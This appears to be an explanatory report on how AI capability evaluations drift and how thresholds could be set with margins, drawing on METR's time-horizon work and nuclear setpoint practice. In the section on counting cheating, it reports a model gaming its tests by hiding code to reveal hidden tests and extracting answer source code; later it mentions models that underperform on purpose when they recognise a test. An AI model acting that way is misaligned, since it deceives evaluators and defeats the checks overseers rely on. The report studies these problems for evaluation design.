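Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that one of the method's creators tried to correct in a METR (2026) note on the method's limitations.

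In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its task suite with a larger one called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 unchanged. It also switched to different testing software. The table compares results for some of the models that METR measured under both setups.

| Model | Horizon, old suite (minutes) | Horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
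|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

With an alert threshold of three hours, GPT-5 would have been 42 minutes below the threshold on the old suite and 34 minutes above it on the new one. The new suite also lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

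METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and to a lesser extent to the software. It says the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals are wide enough to allow for an entirely different draw of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks and should agree more closely.

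In March 2026, METR's horizon estimates changed again without any new runs. The fitting software had contained a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve drops to 50% only near the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a METR (2026) analysis of the method.

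That analysis also tried other defensible choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. The human times are also rough, with about 80% of individual timings falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of the strongest models by about 30%, although the analysis couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

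Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. Without those few surprising failures, the fitted curve could stay high for short tasks and then drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. With an alert threshold of 10 hours, the real record would have triggered an alert and the improved one would not. Anyone who sets a threshold on a fitted quantity like this has to specify the version of the analysis as well as the version of the test.

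### Scores near the ceiling

Such choices matter most when a model nears the limit of what the suite can measure. According to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

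Percentages have the same problem. If a model solves 97 of 100 tasks, only three are left to measure further improvement, so a much stronger successor might also score 97 or 98. Those three are also more likely than the rest to be faulty, because a strong model can solve most tasks that aren't. An alert threshold near 100% therefore can't distinguish a model that has just reached the dangerous level from one that is far beyond it.

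Adding harder tasks restores some of a test's ability to distinguish between the strongest models. METR's next revision came out in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported on public models' ability to do AI research. The revision added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task that required judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A developer who adds work of that kind to a test of well-defined programming changes the ability being measured as well as the difficulty, and adjusting the old threshold can't fully make up for that.

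### Three ways to count cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave three very different horizons for the same runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another it extracted the source code that described the expected answer.

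METR (2026) worked out the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right for a capability threshold. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have done the work honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering it didn't do, although breaking into the grader is a sign of cybersecurity ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, even though this rule seems neutral, and the upper end of the interval is more than a year.

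Using the same rule for every model doesn't prevent drift either. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. If one model cheats on 2% of the long tasks and its successor on 20%, the standard rule will lower the successor's score, and its horizon may fall even though its ability has risen. Cheating can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the task instructions.

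METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That is probably correct, but a developer's own figures replaced an independent test that had stopped working. The more direct remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, which produces another version of the test.

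### The moving comparison group

Some tests for biological risk measure uplift, the difference in success rates between novices who have a model and a control group that has only ordinary tools.

Changes in the control group can also cause drift. Suppose 60% of novices with the model succeed and 30% of the control group do, an uplift of 30 points. Two years later, the developer repeats the trial with the same frozen model. Search engines now give detailed answers to technical questions, so 50% of the control group succeed and uplift falls to 10 points. The model would exceed a 20-point threshold in the first trial but not in the second, although novices who use it are as likely to succeed as before.

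The lower figure correctly describes how much the model adds to what people already have. But for judging how many people could make a dangerous virus, the success rate of the group with the model matters more, and that hasn't changed. OpenAI avoids the problem in theory by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. That baseline is hard to recreate in a laboratory trial, since testers can block websites but can't undo what participants have learned from chatbots over several years. A report that gives both groups' success rates along with the difference at least lets readers see which rate changed.

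The largest trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), shows how hard it would be to notice such a shift. Between June and August 2025, the investigators randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from copies of its genetic material. The investigators preregistered the trial and did not know who was in which group.

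In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

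The completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference in rates runs from 9 points in the internet group's favour to 6 points in the models' favour. If better search tools had raised the internet group's rate from 6.6% to 10% in a repeat of the trial, the change would have been indistinguishable from chance. Reliably detecting even a doubling of the completion rate, from 6% to 12%, would take about 350 people in each group.

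### Linking two versions with reference models

A test that only involves models is much easier to repeat, so the developer can recalibrate a threshold after the test changes by running a frozen reference model on both the old and new versions under the same conditions. Since the model hasn't changed, any lasting difference between its scores must come from the test.

Suppose the reference model scores 40% on the old version of the test and 46% on the new one. The simplest correction adds 6 points to every threshold, so 50% becomes 56%. But a threshold of 95% would become 101%, so a constant shift can't be right over the whole range.

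A common alternative works with log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds of 40% are −0.405 and those of 46% are −0.160, a rise of 0.245. A threshold of 50% has log-odds of 0, so adding 0.245 and converting back gives 56%. A threshold of 80% goes from 1.386 to 1.631, which is about 84%. The correction shrinks as the threshold approaches 100%, as it should if the new tasks are a little easier throughout, because a model that already solves most tasks has fewer left to gain.

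The log-odds rule can also be wrong. If instead the old version contained tasks that no model could pass and the new one repaired them, as in the example of the faulty answer key, all scores would rise by the same proportion. Since 46 is 1.15 times 40, a threshold of 50% would become 57.5% and one of 80% would become 92%. The three rules nearly agree on the lower threshold, which is close to the reference model's score, but differ by 8 points on the higher one.

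The developer can't determine which rule applies from one reference model, but adding a second that scores about 80% on the old version would largely settle the question. The developer should therefore choose reference models that score on both sides of the threshold, including at least one close to it. A model that solves nothing on either version can't be used to measure the difference between them.

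A developer also needs several reference models because a revision doesn't affect all models alike. Linking METR's two suites using only the March 2023 GPT-4 would have lowered a three-hour threshold by 35%, to just under two hours. Using only GPT-5 would have raised it by 55%, to more than four and a half hours. Running one model many times averages out the variation between its runs, but it doesn't reveal whether the new tasks suit that model better than others. If these model-specific effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and are independent, the average of five reference models from different developers has an error of about 1.8 points.

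Old reference models are hard to keep. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its earlier suite. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and others were too weak to affect the trend. Linking works best if the developer runs the reference models on the new version of the test before retiring the old version, while all of them can still be tested.

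### Item response theory and common scales

Test designers in education face the same problem every year, because they can't reuse an exam that last year's students have seen. Many of them use item response theory, which separates the ability of the person from the difficulty of each question. In a common form of the theory, a model with ability *θ* passes task *i* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(*θ* − *b*ᵢ)))

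The difficulty *b*ᵢ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing the task. The discrimination *a*ᵢ is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A statistician estimates all these values together from a table of which models passed which tasks. If two versions of a test share enough unchanged tasks, or if the same models took both, the tasks from both versions end up on one scale. The developer can then set the threshold as a level of ability and calculate the matching score on any version.

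METR's curve is a restricted form of this formula that uses the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested that substitution on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A twofold margin in human time would represent a small difference in ability in the first range and a much larger one in the second.

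The approach assumes that a task's difficulty stays the same. Psychologists call a change in difficulty "item parameter drift". For example, a task becomes easier for later models if its solution appears in their training data. The usual check is to estimate difficulties separately from older and newer models and look for tasks whose difficulty has changed more than the rest. METR did a similar check by comparing public and private tasks, but the result was ambiguous. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some public tasks, which could mean that it had seen them, but it also does well on optimisation tasks in general.

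If solutions to all the tasks leaked at once, every task would become easier by a similar amount, which would look like a rise in ability in the statistics. A frozen reference model can't reveal the leak either, because its training ended before the leak, so its score won't change. The developer needs tasks that no model has seen, and should compare how far the newer models' scores drop on them with how far the reference model's score drops.

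Epoch's Capabilities Index places models that took different tests on one scale by applying the same formula to entire benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When a benchmark becomes too easy, Epoch can replace it with harder ones without restarting the series, as long as enough models have scores on both the old and new benchmarks.

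METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate how fast the company's models are improving, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. It cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A common scale of this kind assumes that one general ability explains most of the differences between models, which is a large assumption for a threshold on a specific danger. A model trained heavily on virology could gain much dangerous knowledge while its index value hardly changed, because few of the benchmarks test knowledge of viruses. Faults in the component benchmarks also affect the index, so contaminated scores on one benchmark raise a model's overall value. The index is more useful for checking whether a result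 on a dangerous-capability test is plausible than for setting the alert threshold.

### Control charts for a frozen model

Linking works when the developer knows that the test has changed. But some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, such as an update to a software package that a task depends on or a new version of the model that marks the answers. A control chart, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment, can reveal these changes.

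The developer first runs the reference model perhaps twenty times in quick succession to measure how much its score normally varies. Suppose it solves 40 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The developer then repeats the run every month and plots the score on a chart with a centre line at 40 and limits three standard deviations away, at 34 and 46. If nothing has changed, a score falls outside the limits only about once in 370 runs, so a score outside them is a good reason to suspend use of the threshold and look for the cause.

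The chart's limits have to come from repeated runs on the same tasks. The formula for a random sample of 100 tasks gives a standard deviation of 4.9, which would put the limits at about 25 and 55. With limits that wide, the chart would miss nearly every change worth finding. The formula includes variation from choosing the tasks, which doesn't arise here because the tasks are the same each month.

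Small shifts take a long time to detect even with the right limits. If the reference model's average rises by 2 points, each monthly run has about a 2% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the developer would wait 44 months on average for a signal. Averaging four runs each month halves the scatter, and with limits narrowed to match, the average wait falls to about six months. Many users of control charts also treat eight results in a row on the same side of the centre line as a signal, which catches a small lasting shift sooner.

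The method depends on the reference model staying frozen. A developer can store its own model's weights and run them on the same software for years. An outside tester usually reaches a model through the company's servers, where the company can put a new version under the same name, change the default amount of reasoning or alter the safety filters. Any of these changes moves the line on the chart, and the tester can't tell whether the test or the model has changed. The company may also withdraw the model, which ends the series.

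An open-weight model on the tester's own computers avoids most of these problems. Running it beside a hosted model also helps identify the cause of a score change, since a fault in the test should normally affect both models, while a change on the company's servers should affect only the hosted one. But the open-weight model has to be strong enough to solve a fair share of the tasks. If it fails nearly all the hard tasks, which matter most near a high threshold, its score will stay flat even when those tasks have become easier.

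## How do engineers handle drift and tolerance in safety instruments, and does it carry over to AI?

Instruments in a nuclear reactor shut it down automatically when a measured quantity, such as coolant pressure, passes a set value. Their readings scatter and drift, as AI test scores do. Drift beyond permitted limits accounted for 10% of the event reports that American plants filed from 1976 to 1978, about 258 a year, according to *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC and the industry have spent decades working out how far ahead of the dangerous value a shutdown has to begin.

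The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), draft guide DG-1141, gives the fullest account of the method, but the NRC never adopted it in that form. The guide in force is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, also titled *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). It is much shorter because it leaves most of the detail to an industry standard it endorses, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018.

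### From the safety limit to the setpoint

In a nuclear reactor, a safety limit is a bound on a physical quantity, set to protect the barriers that contain radioactivity, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. Sensors often can't measure that quantity directly, so engineers calculate which value of something measurable, such as coolant pressure, must trigger a shutdown to keep the reactor within the safety limit. They call this value the analytical limit. Suppose the analytical limit for coolant pressure is 165 bar.

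The total loop uncertainty is how far the pressure that triggers the shutdown may differ from the setting, allowing for every credible influence until the next calibration. If it is 3 bar, the limiting setpoint is 162 bar, the highest value at which a technician may leave the instrument. The plant would normally aim slightly lower, such as 161 bar.

At the next calibration, the technician records the pressure at which the instrument trips before adjusting it, and compares this as-found value with two limits. The first, the allowable value, is the highest as-found value that still gives adequate assurance of a shutdown in time. It leaves room for influences that are absent during calibration, such as an earthquake or the heat of an accident. If those could add 1.6 bar, the allowable value is 163.4 bar. The second, the as-found tolerance, is the most the setpoint should have moved in either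 direction since the last calibration, say 0.8 bar.

An instrument left at 161.0 bar and later found at 162.2 is still below the allowable value, but it has moved by 1.2 bar, so the plant has to investigate. The plant also has to investigate if the instrument is found at 159.8. That error is on the safe side, but an instrument that moves more than expected may be failing.

Each of these terms has a rough counterpart in AI testing:

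| Reactor term | Example | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | calculated, often not measurable | capability threshold |
| Analytical limit | 165 bar | score that corresponds to the capability threshold (60 tasks in the cyber test) |
| Total loop uncertainty | 3 bar | smallest defensible margin |
| Limiting setpoint | 162 bar | highest defensible alert threshold |
| Allowable value | 163.4 bar | highest equivalent of the alert threshold, on the original scale, that is tolerable after the test has shifted |
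| As-found tolerance | ±0.8 bar | most that a frozen reference model's score should move between checks |

The allowable value is the least obvious match, because an alert threshold is a number in a policy document and stays fixed unless the developer changes it. A modern digital setpoint is also fixed. The NRC describes it as a recorded value that does not drift; the sensor drifts instead. Similarly, if a test becomes harder, a threshold of 45 tasks may become equivalent to a threshold of 50 on the earlier test. The developer can decide in advance how high that equivalent may rise before the threshold has to change.

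### Setpoint and trippoint

The setpoint is the value at which an instrument trips under test, or at which engineers intend it to trip. The trippoint is the value at which it really does trip in operation. The NRC's draft relates them as follows:

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error

The setpoint is the fixed value at which an instrument is set to trip. The trippoint, the value at which it actually trips, is a random variable because the technician's test equipment has some error, the instrument drifts after calibration, and an accident may heat it far above the temperature at which it was tested. Engineers therefore choose the setpoint so that nearly all plausible trippoints are safe.

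AI developers need the same distinction. Suppose the alert threshold on the cheap version of the cyber test is 45 tasks, and two models score 45. With a good scaffold and a large token budget, one would solve 52 tasks and the other 64. The alert goes off for both, but the second model has already passed the capability threshold of 60. If a developer publishes only the setpoint of 45, outsiders can't tell what abilities a model might have in use by the time anyone acts.

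The two cases match closely, but engineers know more about the error term because they can put a transmitter in an oven and measure how far heat shifts its reading. An AI developer can run the expensive test on some models, but not with a scaffold that hasn't been written yet.

### Which errors to add and which to combine by squares

Engineers list every source of error and put each in one of two groups. Independent random errors seldom all reach their extremes in the same direction at once, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They add errors that push in one direction directly. With random errors *a*, *b* and *c* and one-directional errors *d* and *e*, the total is

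√(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) + *d* + *e*

For the pressure instrument, suppose the random errors are 1.2 bar from the sensor, 0.6 from the electronics and 0.4 from the calibration equipment. The sum of their squares is 1.96, and its square root is 1.4. The heat of an accident can only push the trippoint upward, by as much as 1.6 bar, so the total margin is 1.4 + 1.6 = 3.0 bar. If the engineer had wrongly treated the heat as another random error, the margin would have been only 2.1 bar, nearly a third too small.

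The NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989) reports that inspectors at Indian Point Unit 2 found several instruments whose errors kept changing in the same direction from one calibration to the next. The plant had not tracked the direction of these changes and had combined the errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, as though they were random. The resulting margins were too small.

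Drift over time also raises the question of whether errors are independent. In the NRC's 2014 draft, an instrument that may drift by 1% in six months gets an allowance of 1% + 1% = 2% for a year. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares would give only 1.4%, but that is right only if the drift in the second half-year is independent of the drift in the first. It may not be, because an instrument that has begun to drift upward may well keep doing so.

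The industry disagreed with making addition a fixed rule. In *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, Hutchins (2014), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy body, accepted addition as the preferred method but argued that extending a short-term figure over a much longer period can make the allowance far too large. The 2021 guide mentions a transmitter specified to drift by 0.25% in six months that has to run for 24 months. Adding the drift for the four six-month periods gives 1.0%, twice the 0.5% obtained by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The NRC describes this debate in the guide but does not repeat the draft's rule. It notes that its staff have generally accepted drift estimates that use statistical prediction.

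In AI tests, random errors are fairly easy to separate from errors that push in one direction. Variation between runs, tasks and pairings of model and scaffold is random, so a developer can combine it by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Weak elicitation makes a test understate what a model can do, and the gap grows over time because users rarely go back to a worse scaffold. These errors have to be added directly. If new scaffolds raise scores by about 3 points every six months, the allowance for a year is 6 points. Combining the two increases by squares would give only 4.2 points and repeat the error at Indian Point by treating elicitation as random noise.

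Adding the one-directional errors is harder to justify for AI, because they affect each other. A better scaffold may let a model use tokens it would otherwise have wasted, so combining it with a larger token budget could produce more than the sum of their separate gains. Gains can also overlap, as those from longer runs and repeated submission do. The safest course is to measure the combined effect by running at least some models with the best scaffold, the largest budget and no refusals.

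The distribution of elicitation error is also unknown. Combining errors by squares assumes that they are independent and that they follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) or at least fit inside one. But most gains from elicitation are small and a few are very large, such as the 35.9-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores on two harnesses at maximum effort. The NRC's draft handles non-normal distributions by using a normal curve wide enough to enclose them. That would work for AI only if developers knew roughly how large the rare gains can be, and so far they have mostly found out after release.

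### The 95/95 criterion

Engineers estimate the size of an error from a limited number of instruments, and a small sample can easily miss the worst cases. The 95/95 criterion allows for this by requiring limits wide enough that the engineer can be 95% confident they contain at least 95% of all errors of that kind. Smaller samples require wider limits.

A simple version shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose an engineer tests *n* instruments and uses the largest error found as the limit. The chance that all *n* errors come from the lowest 95% of the population is 0.95ⁿ, so the engineer's confidence that the limit covers 95% of the population is

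1 − 0.95ⁿ

This reaches 95% at *n* = 59. With six instruments, the confidence is only 26%.

A developer who wants a 95/95 limit on the gain from better elicitation would therefore need to run expensive tests on 59 comparable models, and no developer has that many. Assuming the gains are normally distributed lets the developer test fewer models, but testing only a few raises the limit considerably. Suppose six models gain 12 points on average from a larger token budget, with a standard deviation of 11, which is close to what the UK AI Security Institute found on FrontierMath. The standard multiplier for a one-sided 95/95 limit from six measurements is 3.7, so the allowance is 12 + 3.7 × 11 ≈ 53 points. If the developer knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, the multiplier would be 1.645 and the allowance 30 points, so about 23 of the 53 points come from having tested only six models.

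Nuclear engineers have this problem too. Southern Nuclear, a plant operator, told the NRC through Hutchins's submission that in some cases the samples are too small to meet the criterion at all. When there are too few data for a statistical estimate, the standard that the 2021 guide endorses calls for a bounding estimate, a value that engineers judge large enough to cover the error, with their reasons recorded. The counterpart for AI would be the largest gain that elicitation specialists can defend as plausible, along with their argument for it.

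But engineers can't use bounding estimates for everything. A commenter quoted in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) points out that, under the standard, engineers should have data on drift and basic accuracy. Bounding estimates are meant for rare conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as earthquakes. Under-elicitation affects every AI test, so by the nuclear standard developers should measure it. A bounding estimate of under-elicitation is better than an arbitrary margin, but a nuclear regulator might not accept one.

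The NRC and the industry also disagreed about what the criterion implies. According to the 2014 draft, if 95% of errors lie within the total loop uncertainty, the other 5% are split equally between the safe side and the dangerous side, so the trippoint exceeds the analytical limit at most 2.5% of the time. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the established basis was 5%. Because pressure approaches its limit from only one side, the industry counted errors on that side alone. For a normal distribution, this lowers the margin by 16%, from 1.96 to 1.645 standard deviations. GE Hitachi, a reactor maker, argued that the stricter 2.5% figure would hardly improve safety but could cause considerably more needless shutdowns.

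The NRC largely did what the industry wanted. It dropped the draft and endorsed the revised standard, which requires only that the uncertainty estimate hold at the 95/95 level. It reasoned that plants have several channels measuring the same thing, and that these together with 95/95 give reasonable assurance. One NRC engineer formally dissented from the new guide, but the agency concluded that it needed no changes.

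In the 100-task cyber test, where random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the two rules would differ by only 1.6 points. AI developers could choose either rule with little consequence, since their uncertainty about elicitation is many times larger than that difference.

### Wide limits for setting, narrow limits for checking

Engineers overestimate uncertainty only when they set a limit, because doing so puts the setpoint further from danger. When they check whether an instrument has drifted too far, the NRC advises them to underestimate it. The check is meant to catch an instrument that behaves differently from what the analysis assumed, and a generous tolerance would hide the difference. The industry objected to the NRC's own rule for drift on the same grounds, arguing that oversized allowances would conceal instruments that were wearing out.

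The 2014 draft sets the as-found tolerance to contain 95% of the changes a healthy instrument would show, so a healthy instrument triggers a false alarm in one of every 20 checks. Under the draft, a plant that makes an instrument more accurate may keep the old margin but should normally tighten the tolerance.

A developer can apply the nuclear rule directly to a frozen reference model. Suppose the developer allows 6 points for possible changes in the test when choosing the alert threshold. The reference model in the control-chart example averages 40 with a standard deviation of 2. A check with the same 6-point tolerance would accept any score from 34 to 46, as the chart did. The nuclear rule would narrow that range to about 36 to 44, so a score of 45 would prompt an inspection of the test even though the 6-point allowance covers the change. Of all the reactor practices, this one carries over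 most easily, because the developer can measure a frozen model's normal scatter as often as it likes.

If the required margin is so large that it causes constant false alarms, the draft suggests that the plant look for better instruments, more accurate test equipment or shorter intervals between calibrations. The NRC strongly advises against simply reducing the margin. An AI developer whose margin flags nearly every model will also be tempted to reduce it. Better elicitation during the test would justify a smaller margin, because it removes part of the error that the margin has to cover.

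### Guard bands

Factories face a similar decision when they check whether a product meets its specification. The usual reference is JCGM 106, published in 2012 by the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. It defines a guard band as the gap between the specified limit and the reading at which the inspector accepts the product.

Suppose a rod must be no longer than 100.0 mm, and the standard uncertainty of the measurement is 0.1 mm. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, the inspector accepts only rods that measure 99.8 mm or less. A rod that measures exactly 99.8 mm has about a 2.3% chance of being too long. Without the guard band, the inspector would accept a rod that measured 100.0 mm, which has an even chance of being too long.

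The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. Suppose a speed camera has a standard uncertainty of 2 km/h and the speed limit is 100 km/h. If the police fine only drivers measured above 106 km/h, a driver doing exactly 100 has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly fined. The position of the band depends on who should bear the burden of proof, since the factory has to show that the rod fits and the police have to show that the driver was speeding.

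Developers and regulators could easily overlook that AI thresholds serve both purposes. When a developer decides whether to release a model without extra safeguards, doubt should count against the model. When a regulator decides whether to punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model, doubt should probably favour the developer. In the cyber test, even under the strongest test conditions, random error alone would put the cut-off at about 50 tasks for clearing a model and about 70 for proving a violation, so a score of 60 would do neither.

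An inspector may also use what the factory knows about its products. If the rods average 99.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, a reading of 99.9 mm is probably a little too high, and the chance that the rod is too long falls from 16% to about 2%. A developer could reason similarly from the trend of earlier models, as METR did when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models. But unlike the rods, which all come off the same production line, each generation of AI models comes from a different training process. The trend is weakest as evidence when a model is trained in a new way, which is also when the developer most needs it.

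Metrologists expect inspectors to correct known systematic errors before applying a guard band. If a ruler is 1 mm short, a guard band of 0.2 mm won't cover the error. Similarly, a guard band on an AI evaluation threshold won't be adequate if it leaves out the effect of weak elicitation.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Before a factory relies on a gauge, it often has several people measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is the variation in results when one person measures the same part repeatedly with the same gauge, and reproducibility is the variation between different people's results. In the car industry, the usual handbook for these studies is the Automotive Industry Action Group's *Measurement Systems Analysis* manual.

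Suppose three inspectors measure ten parts three times each. The standard deviation is 0.03 mm for repeatability and 0.04 mm for reproducibility, so the measurement error is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 mm. If the parts themselves vary by 0.12 mm, the total is √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13 mm, and measurement error is 38% of it. By the manual's rule of thumb, a gauge is good below 10% and generally unacceptable above 30%, so this one fails.

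In AI testing, the parts are models and the inspectors are testing teams, scaffolds or judges. If repeated runs vary by 2 points and the pairing of model and scaffold adds 3.5 points, the figure from Terminal-Bench, the combined measurement error is 4.0 points. For that error to stay under 30% of the total standard deviation of scores, the total would have to be at least 13 points. Such a test can separate weak models from strong ones but can't detect small differences between strong models.

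Researchers who use AI judges have begun to run studies of this kind. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) and *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), both about the reliability of models as judges or observers, cite the car industry's manual. *MÖVE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the German public sector, checks repeatability by having GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times on each measure. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell good models from bad ones but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) addresses reproducibility by comparing eight judge models.

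Most published evaluations lack the data for such an analysis. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides the variation in a judged score among the systems, the items, the judges and their interactions. If each judge scores each answer only once, the tester can't separate ordinary noise from a judge's real tendency to treat a particular system's answer to a particular item differently, so each judge in the study scores every answer three times. As in Messing's analysis, part of the error remains however many items the tester adds. Factory engineers would call this a reproducibility problem and would add inspectors instead of parts.

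The method carries over with little change, as long as the models stay frozen during the study, which outside testers often can't guarantee.

### Objections to treating AI tests as instruments

A bar of pressure means the same in every country because laboratories trace their gauges to common standards, but there is no standard unit for an AI's hacking ability. Welty and colleagues observe that a benchmark often becomes a standard merely because it is the first or largest of its kind, and that researchers then seldom question its reliability.

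The lack of a unit matters less than it seems to, because most of the reactor method needs only a stable relationship between the reading and the limit. A frozen reference model can help keep that relationship stable. The closest physical parallel is a thermocouple built by the UK's National Physical Laboratory and described in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024). Thermocouples read temperature from a voltage and drift when they get very hot. This one contains a small piece of metal. When the metal melts, the reading pauses at a plateau, and because the melting point is known, the device can correct its own drift. A reference model also provides a fixed point, but the developer doesn't know where that point lies on the scale of ability. The developer can therefore use it to detect that a test has changed, but not to determine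 what any score means.

The hardest part of the problem is setting the limit itself. Physics determines a reactor's analytical limit, at least approximately, whereas in the cyber test experts judged that 60 solved tasks correspond to the capability threshold. If the right number was 45, even a correctly calculated margin below 60 may be too small. Reactor makers typically keep some extra margin between the analytical limit and the safety limit, according to comments from the reactor company NuScale in Hutchins's submission. Developers could do the same by asking several experts which score corresponds to the capability threshold and using one of the lower answers. They could then use the reactor method to set a margin below that score, but not to check whether the experts were right.

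Water pressure doesn't depend on whether anyone is reading the gauge, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently or underperform on purpose. Engineers do allow for some conditions that are present in use but absent during testing. The allowable value for an instrument leaves room for earthquakes, and engineers can work out how much by shaking the instrument and measuring the effect. A developer has no comparable bound on how much ability a model could hide. It is more honest to treat deliberate underperformance as a separate question, which the developer has to answer before the score counts as a measurement, than to add a few points to the margin. The objection is stronger for tests of behaviour, where the instrument analogy may fail.

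Engineers schedule calibration on the assumption that drift builds up gradually, but an AI test can change overnight when somebody releases a better scaffold. Reactor instruments can also drift faster than expected. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation Uncertainty of Wolsong Units* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 2000) describes water-level transmitters at a South Korean plant that were due for calibration every three or four years. After only two years, half of a set of twelve were outside their limits, and some had passed the values assumed in the safety analysis. At one unit, the problem appeared within a few months.

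The operators responded by comparing two separate sets of transmitters every week and recalibrating within a week when a signal went out of limits. They also began recalculating the uncertainties and changing the calibration intervals. Between full evaluations, an AI developer can likewise compare results from two different tests of the same ability and look into any sudden disagreement.

Some jumps are foreseeable because they follow a change someone makes. In 1985, inspectors found that the Dresden plant had replaced mechanical instruments in Unit 3 with electronic ones that drifted more and responded more slowly, then set them to the old setpoints. The NRC found similar cases at the Hatch and Farley plants. A developer who adopts a new scaffold or a harder set of tasks but keeps the old alert threshold makes the same mistake. The nuclear remedy is to redo the analysis after every such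 change, regardless of the schedule.

### What else protects a reactor

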